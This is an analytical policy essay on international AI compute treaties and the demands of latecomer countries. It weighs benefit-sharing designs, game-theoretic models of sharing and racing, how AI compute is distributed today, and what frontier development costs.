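Dar also warned that a safety agenda could become a strategy of "technological exclusion" if a few countries set the pace and restrictions held the others back. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) quotes Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, as saying that countries first had to be able to seize the opportunities and that governance was "not about regulating at the very beginning".

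The suspicion has some basis. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that the United States rejected international controls on AI when the Security Council discussed them. President Trump has also dismissed concerns about AI risk as a "hoax". Yet three months earlier, his government had cut foreigners off from an advanced model, citing national security. Latecomers have little reason to trust the motives of a government that restricts others while refusing international limits on its own developers.

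An extra developer adds the same risk whether the person warning about it is sincere or wants to protect a monopoly. Some warnings also come from countries with no lead to defend. Finland and Norway, which have no frontier developer, launched an appeal in September for independent evaluation and testing before deployment. The Norwegian government says 22 leaders supported it at the start.

A country can also use equity as a pretext. An article in Himal Southasian rejected the idea that India had tested its bomb to fight "nuclear apartheid". It argued that the nuclear threat to India had fallen over the previous decade, and that the principled arguments had nothing to do with the real reason for the tests.

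Motives are hard to establish, so a better test is whether the countries proposing a limit would accept it themselves. A cap is unlikely to be an attempt to protect a monopoly if it cuts American and Chinese training runs first and latecomers help choose the inspectors.

### Equality that makes everyone less safe

Philosophers call a change "levelling down" if it makes people more equal by making some worse off and nobody better off. If every country had its own frontier developer and the chance of catastrophe rose for all of them, the world might be more equal only through levelling down.

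The objection doesn't quite apply to a single newcomer, which may gain bargaining power or protection from coercion. Suppose a country values having its own developer as much as a half-point cut in its chance of disaster, and each new developer adds 0.1 points to every country's chance of disaster. A country that enters alone comes out 0.4 points ahead. If thirty countries enter, each gains half a point but bears about 3 points of extra risk, so all of them would be better off if none had entered. The benefit of having a developer may also shrink as neighbours catch up, as Pakistan did in 1998 when it tested nuclear weapons about two weeks after India.

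Equality can also come from limiting the incumbents. Singh maintained that eliminating nuclear weapons everywhere would make both India and the rest of the world safer. The equivalent for AI would be to lower the cap on incumbents' compute rather than add developers. This would narrow the gap between the tiers and probably reduce the danger, but it would not give latecomers any of AI's benefits.

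### What latecomers ask for

Latecomers' formal requests rarely include enough compute to train a frontier model. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026). In its statement there, the Group of 77 (2026) predicted that the next divide would be over "access to the capacity to shape technology", but it asked for lasting help with skills and institutions, voluntary financing, a forum that leads to practical partnerships, and better coordination within the United Nations.

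The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, demanded more in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It wants mandatory technology transfer, a Global Fund on AI, national control over training data and a part in setting approaches to safety. It also argues that access does not amount to inclusion if a country lacks the capability to use it. In UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs likewise called for "capacity, not access alone". In these documents, capacity mostly means infrastructure, skills and institutions able to test AI systems, none of which requires a national frontier developer.

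Campaigners borrow more directly from climate policy. *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), from the Forum and the Global South Alliance, describes the present order as neocolonial because poorer countries supply labour, minerals, land and water for an industry they do not control. It calls for global public compute and for common but differentiated responsibilities, the climate principle that all countries share a duty to act, but those with more responsibility and resources should do more.

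African governments have also raised the subject of minerals. Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, linked AI infrastructure to cobalt and backed a fund for capacity-building. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, demanded a say for Africa in shaping the rules and more processing of African minerals on the continent. Cobalt may give Congo a little of the leverage that most latecomers lack.

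India comes closest to claiming a right to develop advanced models, but the outcomes of the summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026 were milder. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) reports that 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed a declaration that refers to enabling all countries to "develop, adopt and deploy AI". One of the summit's main results was the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes as a voluntary framework for affordable access to basic AI resources and support for local innovation.

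China sides with developing countries at the United Nations but already has frontier developers of its own. Chen describes China's offer to the global South as a package of training and infrastructure combined with a bid for more influence over global rules. Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, a Chinese initiative. A second supplier such as China would help a latecomer that the United States had cut off, but the latecomer would still depend on a foreign power.

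Chan thinks most of South-East Asia can live with some dependence. The region is unlikely to reproduce the whole chain of AI production, and trying might not be a sensible use of public money. Governments will probably combine American and Chinese technology, choosing whatever suits each task. Who has the most capable model matters less to them than whether they can afford one that works in Vietnamese or Bahasa Indonesia, and whether a foreign government can take it away.

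Most of these requests would leave the number of frontier developers unchanged. Latecomers may still want frontier compute, because diplomats often ask only for what they expect to get. India's position could harden if another supplier cut it off.

### What a substitute would have to provide

A treaty that denied latecomers their own frontier compute would need to offer something else in return, and that substitute would have to meet all five claims:

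- **Material gain:** benefits that reach citizens and go beyond what falling prices and freely available models would have brought them anyway.
- **Dependable access:** affordable systems that work in local languages, with a practical way to change suppliers.
- **Security against being cut off:** an arrangement that no single government or company can end, such as locally held models with enough chips to run them.
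- **A voice:** enough influence over decisions about risk to restrict an incumbent as well as a newcomer.
- **Self-determination:** the means to adapt, test and build AI below the frontier, and a date for reviewing who may develop it at the frontier.

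## The proposal to centralise development and share the benefits

Supporters of centralisation propose that one project, or a very few, train the most capable models, and that latecomer nations give up frontier training in return for a share of what those projects produce. This would limit accidents, leaks and racing while still spreading the gains from AI. But a latecomer would give up its option to build when it signs, while the benefits would arrive over decades, from a project that may by then no longer need its cooperation.

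### Resources, access and proceeds

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis et al.) distinguishes three things that can be shared: the resources needed to develop AI, access to finished systems, and the money AI earns.

The resources that could be shared include compute, training data, skilled people and knowledge of how to train models. Governments could pool compute, much as European countries pool money for particle physics at CERN, or pay for developers in poorer countries to rent compute over the internet. Of the ways to share benefits, sharing resources does the most to build a local industry, but a recipient could use the compute to train a dangerous model, and new competitors near the frontier could push everyone to skimp on testing. Cloud companies could reduce the danger by checking what kind of work customers run on their chips and refusing frontier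 training runs.

Chips are also of little use to a country without engineers, data and reliable electricity, and engineers often leave. In 2022, only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there. Dennis and colleagues add that taking chips from the leading developers could delay medical or scientific advances that would have reached the recipients anyway.

Access can mean an application, a hosted model that local companies build on, or a model whose weights anyone can download. Hosted models are easier to police because the developer can close accounts, but they are less dependable because the developer can also cut off a whole country. Price and poor internet connections also limit access. In early 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month, at least a fifth of average income in the poorest countries, and about a third of the world's people had no reliable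 internet connection.

The proceeds could come from companies that give away part of their profits, or from governments that tax those profits and spend the revenue abroad. If frontier developers one day earned $1 trillion a year and gave away a tenth, that would be about $15 each for the 6.5 billion people outside the United States and China, or about $140 each for the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty. The $140 would be a large sum in countries where the average income is below $1,145 a year. Sharing money doesn't directly give anyone a dangerous capability, although a government could spend it on chips. The main difficulty is getting anyone to pay. Rich countries have long aimed to give 0.7 percent of national income in aid, but in 2023 only five of 31 exceeded that target.

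Some sharing may also be redundant, because prices for a given level of AI performance have fallen quickly and people in more than 150 countries have downloaded free models. If a treaty offered latecomers only what they would soon get from the market anyway, they would give up frontier training and gain nothing in return.

Because each channel has different weaknesses, some proposals combine them. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer and nonproliferation of dangerous capabilities. Its definition of benefit sharing requires safety, so a transfer that spread a dangerous capability would not qualify. The definition leaves open who judges what is dangerous, and the designs below differ widely on this.

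### Who builds, who decides and who receives

O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) takes its name from Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that promoted civilian nuclear technology. It proposes a coalition of states, probably led by the United States, that would regulate frontier AI at home, keep high-risk models from spreading to non-members and share benefits with countries that joined. The benefits would compensate members for the cost of regulation. Companies in member states would still build the models, so the proposal limits who may develop frontier AI but does not merge development into a single project.

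*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out two complementary schemes. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries could import large quantities of the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their rules for frontier AI. The agreement would need active support from only a few places, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, because their companies dominate production. It would cover a tiny share of the market, since fewer than one chip in 400,000 is this advanced. A latecomer that met the standard could buy the chips and train its own models.

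Belfield's other scheme is a partnership between the American government, its democratic allies and leading companies. They would share the cost of enormous computing clusters, which would probably be in the United States and under American security. Belfield considers three ways to make decisions: unanimity, one vote for each state, and votes weighted by financial contribution. All three risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted, so Belfield expects the American government to decide and its partners to accept being consulted. Participating countries could use the finished model over the internet, or licensed organisations in each country could hold a copy.

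The two schemes conflict at a later stage. If the partnership went well, its members might sell advanced chips to it first, or even exclusively, for a time. Certified countries outside the partnership would then lose the chips that had been their reward for adopting the rules.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative, mainly to serve people whom the market neglects. The Collaborative could develop its own models or commission them from existing companies, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi negotiates bulk purchases for poor countries. It could also reserve access for countries that agreed to regulate AI strictly. Ho and colleagues doubt that access alone would do much for development where schools, infrastructure and local businesses are weak. They also warn that the most useful models are general-purpose, which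 makes them hard to distribute widely without spreading dangerous capabilities.

An international monopoly would go furthest. Its members would jointly own one project and forbid frontier training everywhere else, including in their own companies.

| Design | Who builds | Who decides | Who receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Regulated companies in member states | A coalition, probably led by the United States | Members |
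| Secure Chips Agreement | Companies in any certified country | An international agency and the chip-producing states | Certified countries, which may buy chips |
| Allied partnership | The United States, its allies and companies | Mainly the American government | Participants, with the United States first |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Companies under contract, or the Collaborative | Its members, by rules still to be settled | Underserved countries and members |
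| International monopoly | One jointly owned project | Members, by whatever votes the treaty gives them | Members, on the treaty's terms |

Belfield rates the allied partnership above a private or purely national project on five of seven criteria, including legitimacy and safety, but ranks it last for feasibility. The comparison covers only Western projects. The governments of Kenya or Bangladesh might see a partnership of a dozen rich democracies as hardly more legitimate than an American project, because they would have no vote in either.

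### Why a promise of cash can collapse

All these designs depend on the builders continuing to share after they have pulled ahead. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager examine when a leader would keep sharing. In their model, a leading state and a lagging one do research that could end in a transformative breakthrough. The research also produces ordinary discoveries, which bring immediate benefits, and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. The state that makes the breakthrough gains in every later period, while the other loses.

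Suppose the leader pays the laggard not to do research. The gap between them widens because only the leader is making discoveries. Eventually the laggard is so far behind that it would not bother to race even without the money, so the leader can stop paying.

The laggard can foresee this. Suppose the gap grows by one step a year, the laggard would give up once it was five steps behind, and the leader has promised it $10 billion a year. When the laggard is four steps behind, it can expect only one more payment. If its remaining chance of winning is worth more than $10 billion, it will resume research immediately. The leader foresees this and sees no point in paying at four steps either. The same reasoning then applies at three steps and at two, until the leader has no reason to make even the first payment. Paying everything at the start doesn't help, because the laggard could take the money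 and race.

Cash payments fail, while sharing technology succeeds, when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is still a long way off. If discoveries are rare, cash can work, because even the last stage of payments could last so long that the laggard would rather have the money. In some versions of the model, only cash works.

Hosted access probably has the same weakness as cash. A country that uses the leader's models over the internet gets useful services but does not learn how to build such models. As its ability to compete fades, the leader has less reason to keep providing the service on good terms.

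### A pact that enforces itself

The alternative is a pact in which the laggard stops its research and the leader shares one older advance each time it makes a new one. The gap stays the same size, so the laggard could still resume the race if the leader stopped sharing. The leader shares to avoid that race, and the laggard complies to keep receiving advances. Both also suffer fewer accidents, because only the leader does research and it shares only what it has already tested.

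*The IAEA Solution* includes a worked example in which research yields a discovery in 40 percent of periods, each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being the breakthrough, and the harm from losing is four times the benefit of winning. If the laggard is one step behind, it prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more steps behind, the leader would rather race than share, because it will probably win anyway. Both prefer the pact only when the laggard is two steps behind. The breakthrough takes 25 periods on average, and by then the leader has shared about nine advances.

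If losing is only as bad as winning is good, the pact fails however far apart the two sides are. The laggard would accept it even from one step behind, but a race poses too little risk to the leader for it to share anything. High stakes can therefore make a bargain possible, but only if the gap is neither too large nor too small.

Whether a pact can work also depends on the value of ordinary discoveries. If the value is low, a state that is far behind drops out without being offered anything. If it is very high, both states want as many discoveries as they can make, and no pact holds. The narrow range of gaps at which a pact can work appears when the value is between these extremes.

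A state far behind the leader has some bargaining power if accidents are likely or severe enough. The leader may then keep sharing the benefits, however large its lead, just to stop the other state from doing dangerous research. In practice this could reward recklessness, since a weak state with a careless AI programme might get a better offer than one with a careful programme or none.

The pact can survive some cheating. If the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, the laggard may still decide that the cost of the research and the danger of an accident outweigh its small chance of winning. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can promise to share one advance at fixed intervals. But a leader that goes a long time without a discovery may have nothing left to share, and the laggard cannot tell whether the leader is unlucky or cheating.

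The larger limitation is that the pact ends with the leader's breakthrough. Neither side can act in the model after that, and the laggard is left worse off for having lost. The model shows how a leader might be induced to share ordinary advances before the breakthrough, but the leader has no reason in it to share the gains from the breakthrough itself, which are the main thing supporters of centralisation promise.

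### What full centralisation takes away

Stafford and Trager's pact needs a second state that could compete at the frontier and chooses not to. Full centralisation would eventually remove that state. If a single project held all the frontier chips and employed most of the people who knew how to use them, nobody could credibly threaten to resume the race. Promises to share the benefits would therefore be hardest to believe under full centralisation, even though it is the safest arrangement on paper.

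Most latecomers are probably too far behind to make such a threat even now. The pact suits the United States and China better than the United States and Kenya. A group of latecomers could pool researchers and compute until they were close enough to make the threat, but this might start the race they were offering to avoid.

American allies have more leverage because they supply chips, chipmaking machines and other things the builders need. Belfield points out that they could threaten to build their own project if the United States excluded them. Belfield doubts they would carry out the threat, because the Asian allies depend on American protection, but thinks the threat might still get them better terms.

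Chip designers might be able to give latecomers leverage they would otherwise lack. Belfield describes hardware that would start a frontier training run only after several parties approved it with cryptographic keys. If a group of latecomers held one of the keys, it could block the project's next run until the project delivered what it owed. The group would have some of the bargaining power of a rival without adding another developer that could cause accidents. But the technology needs more research, the country hosting the chips might find a way to bypass the restriction, and the group could use its veto to demand more than the treaty promised.

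A key also becomes worthless once the project can get what it wants without another training run. A latecomer is therefore safer if it receives as much as possible before then, in forms that the project cannot take back, such as money already spent on schools and power stations or a model already running on local machines. A promise to share the profits of superintelligence offers less protection because the project could later break it.

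### A pledge that changes the race

A promise to share future profits may be hard to enforce, but it could make the AI race safer if developers believed it. Under a windfall clause, a company commits in advance to giving away a large part of any extraordinary profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a pledge to Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, in which the winner's AI causes a disaster if it is unsafe.

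Let w be the share of the winnings that every firm pledges to a common cause. Let d measure how much a firm dislikes giving to that cause, from 0 if the gift is as good as keeping the money to 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. As before, e is the firm's enmity towards its rivals. The value of winning safely falls from 1 to 1 − wd. The value of a rival's safe victory becomes 1 − wd − (1 − w)e, because the pledged share goes to the same cause whoever wins and only the rest is worth fighting over. The firms therefore behave as if their enmity were

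e(1 − w)/(1 − wd).

This is lower than e whenever w is above 0 and d is below 1, and lower enmity makes the race safer.

The table applies this to two firms that know each other's capability, with e = ½, d = 0.3 and a maximum capability (µ) of 2.

| Share of winnings pledged | Chance of disaster | Expected value to each firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0.58 |
| Half | 14% | 0.62 |
| 90 percent | 3% | 0.68 |
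| All | 0% | 0.70 |

Each firm gains from the pledge, even though it would give away most of what it won, because it is much more likely to survive. Two firms would accept a full pledge as long as d was below about 0.42. With five firms, the race without a pledge is so dangerous that this limit on d rises to about 0.67, and they would agree even if they disliked the cause more than losing to a rival.

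Bova and colleagues also consider a firm that already knows it is ahead. Suppose its lead allows it a safety level of 0.6, and d is 0.4. If every firm pledged 53 percent of its winnings, the leader could take full precautions without being overtaken, and its expected value from the race would rise from 0.60 to 0.79. It would therefore have no reason to withdraw from a pledge of that size.

Under a compute treaty, payments to latecomers could therefore reduce the danger from the remaining developers, even though the latecomers are not in the race. The effect depends on what the developers think of the recipients. An American company might hardly mind paying for vaccines in Malawi but would mind a great deal if the money helped a foreign government fund a competitor.

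The results concern firms, and assume that everyone signs and the winner pays. A state that fears for its security might stay as hostile even if its rival promised to give away some profits. Bova and colleagues show that firms would often want to keep the agreement during the race, but not that the winner would want to keep it afterwards. They acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

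Companies' experience with voluntary limits on profit is not encouraging. OpenAI capped investors' returns and committed anything above the cap to a nonprofit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to abandon the cap to attract investment. Anthropic's legal form lets it weigh the public benefit against its shareholders' interests but does not require it to give away profits above any level.

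### Access for chosen countries and partners

AI companies already decide country by country who may use their models. According to Dennis and colleagues, in January 2025 OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in seven UN member states, and Anthropic did not offer Claude in nine. Both lists included China, Iran and Russia. The American directive of June 2026, which led India to plan its own AI infrastructure, was much broader because it also cut off Fable 5 users in friendly countries.

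A developer can have good reasons to limit its strongest model to selected partners for a while. Ho and colleagues suggest that early access to advanced AI could help experts study new threats and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure before similar models spread. However, the choice of partners determines whose infrastructure gets repaired. When an American company fixes a flaw in software that everyone uses, a hospital in Nairobi benefits, but nobody outside Kenya is likely to look for flaws in the hospital's own patient database, which may face the same attackers a few months later.

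A treaty could require developers to include defenders from every member country in these early releases. Each additional partner would increase the risk of leaks, but hosted access would limit what could leak, because partners would not hold the weights. The treaty could also set a date by which a developer must either offer the model to all members or explain to them why it is still too dangerous. Without a date, a restriction that began as a precaution could become a permanent commercial or military advantage.

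### The charge of dependence

In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) expect benefit sharing on its present course to entrench the power of the United States and China. They think it will become a form of soft power, like foreign aid, in which poorer countries have to choose a patron. They cite global health, where countries have supplied genetic samples for research but usually not received a fair share of the resulting products. They also object to the word "sharing" because it can disguise dependence and the extraction of resources behind the benefits.

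Dennis and colleagues describe how a donor could exploit that dependence. A government might restrict a technology that would have spread through ordinary trade, then offer to relax the restriction in exchange for concessions. Or it might provide AI on generous terms until hospitals and ministries relied on it, then threaten to withdraw it. Conditions on access can do similar damage without any threat. A recipient that has to use one company's cloud service, or promise not to develop competing models, may become less able to build its own industry than it was before.

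One reply is to give recipients votes. Equal votes for every state would protect them best, but the countries paying for the project would probably not accept being outvoted. Votes based on contributions would leave the poorest countries with almost none. A compromise could reserve equal voting for a few matters, such as whether to suspend a member's access, and leave technical decisions to the builders. Under any of these arrangements, decisions would still have to be enforceable against the country that hosts the data centres.

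Dennis and colleagues discuss a second possibility, a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. The fund would grow with the companies' value, so it would pay more the more AI disrupted the world economy. It would also give recipients a legal claim, which is harder to cancel than an annual aid budget. But the host government could tax the dividends heavily or freeze the shares, and ordinary shareholders cannot require a company to keep serving their country.

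Guaranteed supply more directly addresses the danger of being cut off. Ho and colleagues mention the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear fuel bank as a precedent for an international body that holds a sensitive technology. An equivalent for AI could keep copies of capable models in several countries, with enough reserved chips to run them if a supplier withdrew. The bank would need regular updates to stay useful, and every copy would need protection from theft. Keeping the stored models a year or two behind the frontier would reduce what a thief could gain.

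Hardware controls could undermine such a guarantee. Belfield describes chips that would slow down or stop working unless they regularly received a certificate from another party. A country that owned such chips would in effect be renting them. If several governments issued the certificates jointly, and no one government could revoke them, the system would preserve some control over misuse without letting a single supplier disable the chips that another country's hospitals rely on.

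India may be able to negotiate for terms like these. Wiaterek and Snoeij note that it is OpenAI's second-largest market and an important source of growth for Google, so India could threaten to close its market, which would cost both companies revenue. Smaller countries would have to bargain together, as they do in trade talks. Market power is also more compatible with centralisation than the ability to race is, because a country can use it without training a frontier model. But it lasts only as long as the builders need customers, and a government-funded project may need them less than a company does.

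### How well each channel meets the five claims

The table rates each channel against what latecomers are asking for. The ratings are rough judgements and assume that the recipient has the electricity and internet connections to use what it receives.

| What a latecomer receives | Material gain | Dependable access | Security against cut-off | Voice | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
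| Advanced chips in the country | Partial | Partial | Partial | None | Strong |
| Subsidised cloud computing | Partial | Partial | Weak | None | Partial |
| Hosted models | Strong | Partial | Weak | None | Weak |
| Downloaded models and chips to run them | Strong | Strong | Strong, but the models age | None | Partial |
| Annual payments | Strong if large | Partial | Weak | None | Weak |
| Shares in AI companies | Strong if profits are large | Weak | Partial | Partial | Weak |

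Downloaded models do best overall, but because they can't be taken back, a treaty could safely share only those whose dangers were well understood. Chips do more for self-determination, but their owner would still depend on foreign factories for the next generation of chips.

Hosted models and annual payments could do the most for ordinary people soonest, and they add no frontier developers. They are also the easiest benefits for a donor to stop. A latecomer that accepted only these would give up its own frontier programme for benefits that another country's next government could cancel.

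Receiving chips, models or money does not give a country a say in how others develop AI. Dennis and colleagues propose "sharing governance" as a separate benefit, and it is clearly needed. Only the G7 countries, with 9 percent of the world's people, belonged to all seven of the recent international AI initiatives covered in a United Nations report, while 118 countries belonged to none. A real vote for latecomers would use little of the builders' compute and create no new copies of a model, but it would let latecomers delay or forbid things the builders wanted to do. That may be why Belfield's partnership offers consultation instead.

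Centralisation cannot meet countries' claim to self-determination at the frontier while it lasts. A later review of who may build frontier systems would be meaningless unless latecomers had enough trained people and working data centres to take up a frontier programme if the rules changed. The same people and data centres would let latecomers leave the treaty early, which would worry the builders but also give them a reason to keep their promises.

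## Would sharing compute create more frontier developers?

The arguments about racing, misuse and concentration matter to a compute treaty only if sharing compute would change the number of frontier developers. Dividing a capped total equally per person would probably change who the developers are, or slow them down, more than it would increase their number. Most countries' shares would be too small to train a leading model, and few governments could afford the chips needed to use a larger share.

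### Who holds AI compute now

The United States has accounted for about 72 percent of new AI computing power since 2022, and its share is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), an article in the Taiwanese press, reported 78 percent for the first half of 2026, citing the research group Epoch AI. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of the computing power, because many of its chips are less powerful.

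Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power depend on what analysts count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates about an eighth. Smuggled chips alone may make up a third of China's total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. A treaty that counted only declared purchases would start from badly wrong figures.

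Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic rent rather than own nearly all the compute they use, and they rent it from companies like these. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest ran social media feeds, image generators and smaller language models, among other things.

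In principle, then, a treaty could give latecomers a lot of compute without taking any from frontier developers, but this may not remain possible. If OpenAI and Anthropic began with a fifth of the world's compute and quadrupled their amount every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80 percent of it within five years.

Few other countries have much AI computing power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no large, publicly known concentration of working AI chips.

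A country with large data centres may have no frontier developer. Malaysia hosts several in Johor, but Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, caution that neither hosting an activity nor being home to the company behind it gives a government control over it. If a treaty counted compute by location, foreign companies could use up Malaysia's entire share without Malaysia training any models.

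### What a place at the frontier costs

The most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as the run for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. But the final run is only a small part of the total cost. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that only a tenth of it went on the final runs for released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. Costs have since risen steeply. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

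A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to run. With the upfront cost spread over the useful lives of the buildings and equipment, the total is about $8.5 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. The largest data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, is slightly bigger than one gigawatt, with computing power equal to almost 1.5 million H100s. The size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a country that plans for today's frontier may be behind it before construction ends.

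Many governments could not pay such sums. Grigorian (2026) points out in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that public debt is already high across much of the developing world and leaves little room for expensive AI policies. A country of 80 million people with an average income of $1,145 a year, the upper limit for the poorest group of countries, would have a national income of about $92 billion. A single one-gigawatt data centre would cost 9 percent of that every year. India is far richer in total, but the $5 billion annual fund that some Indians want for sovereign AI would cover less than 60 percent of the annual cost of one such data centre.

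Electricity and construction time matter too. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that 30 gigawatts of AI data centres would need about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90 percent of the United Kingdom's. Each country could still support a few large sites. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that a site's returns depend more on how soon it can start operating than on electricity prices or taxes. In their ranking of possible locations, India would rise from fifth to second, behind the United Arab Emirates, if it could build a year faster. That would attract data centres to India, though foreign companies might own them.

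### One hundred units, shared by population

Suppose a treaty caps the world's AI compute at its end-of-2025 level, about 20 million H100s, and divides it into 100 units, shared equally per person. Suppose also that a frontier developer needs 10 units, or 2 million H100s. That is slightly more than the 1.7 million OpenAI was using for all purposes.

If nobody pooled or traded shares, there could be at most two frontier developers, fewer than today. India would receive about 18 units and China 17, enough for each to support one. The United States would receive 4, less than half of what one developer needs and half of what OpenAI was using. Indonesia would get 3.5, Pakistan 3.1 and Nigeria 2.9. Progress at the frontier would probably slow for some years, because the American laboratories would drop out and India would have little experience of running a frontier developer.

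The result changes if a developer needs less compute. The last column of the table shows how many developers the cap could support if countries combined or split their shares with nothing left over.

| Units a frontier developer needs | Countries with enough on their own | Most developers the cap could support |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | 5 |
| 10 | 2 (China and India) | 10 |
| 5 | 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 5 (also Indonesia, Pakistan and the United States) | 33 |
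| 2 | 8 (also Bangladesh, Brazil and Nigeria) | 50 |
| 1 | About 19 | 100 |

The number of countries that could support a frontier developer alone starts to rise once a developer needs less than about 4 units of compute. China and India could also split their shares, and each could support three developers if a developer needed 5 units. A low threshold is plausible, since xAI, which Epoch AI counts among the five best-supplied frontier developers, was using little more than 3 units at the end of 2025.

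Resale could raise or lower the number of frontier developers. At a threshold of 10, the United States would need only 6 more units to qualify, and could get them by buying Indonesia's and Nigeria's shares. There would then be three frontier developers, including the United States, which already is one. The countries other than China, India and the United States would hold 61 units between them, enough for six developers. But the highest bidders would probably be American companies that already have customers and revenue. If they bought all 61 units, the United States would hold 65, not far below its recent share of new compute, and the treaty would mainly have moved money to the sellers.

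New frontier developers are more likely if the buyers are rich countries without one, such as Japan or Saudi Arabia, or if the treaty limits how much compute any buyer may hold. A limit of 15 units each would prevent a monopoly, but it would also keep the number of holders from falling below seven as long as all 100 units are in use.

A country with a permit would also have to pay for the chips. The largest American sites have computing power equal to about 1.2 million H100s per gigawatt, so 10 units would need about 1.7 gigawatts. That would cost around $63 billion up front, or $14 billion a year with the initial cost spread over time. India's proposed fund would cover about 3.5 units, so India would need private or foreign money to use even the minimum. For the country of 80 million, its one-unit share would cost $1.4 billion a year, or 1.5 percent of national income.

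### How efficiency spreads a capability

A threshold measured in compute does not stay put, because developers keep finding ways to do more with less. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, break this process into two steps. An investment of i dollars buys a number of operations, f_h(i), which depends on the price and speed of chips. A training algorithm then turns those operations into a level of performance, so that

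performance = f_a(f_h(i)).

Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. Training a model to classify images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

Efficiency gains have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so those who could already reach that level can go further. Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three developers: a company that spends heavily to advance the frontier, a smaller company and an individual. Efficiency gains bring a new capability within reach of each in that order. By the time the individual has it, the first company has moved well beyond it.

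The 100 units show how this would work under a cap. Suppose that a capability needs 10 units today and that better algorithms halve the requirement every nine months, as they did for one image-recognition task between 2012 and 2022. After 18 months it would need 2.5 units, and seven countries would each have enough on their own. After 27 months it would need 1.25 units, and about fifteen countries would have enough. But by then India's 18 units could do what would take 144 units today. The number of countries that can reach an old capability therefore overstates the number of developers at the frontier, though it is the right count for dangers that begin at a fixed level of capability, such as help with making a weapon.

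The leaders' advantage has often grown because they have increased their spending faster than others and kept their best algorithms private. A cap would stop them from pulling ahead by spending more, but they could still keep their algorithms private and use stronger AI to speed up their own research.

Followers catch up fastest when more compute stops improving performance. Classifiers of handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so later leaders had almost no room to improve. Pilz and colleagues call this limit a performance ceiling. General-purpose AI has no obvious ceiling yet, but particular capabilities may. For example, once a model can find every flaw in a simple program, a better model can't find more.

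### A few months behind

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, show how quickly capabilities spread without a treaty. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put their average lag behind the best closed models at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on an index that combines many tests, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.5. The lag varies by subject, and in October 2026 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity was six to seven months behind. Models small enough to run on a home computer took up to a year to match the frontier.

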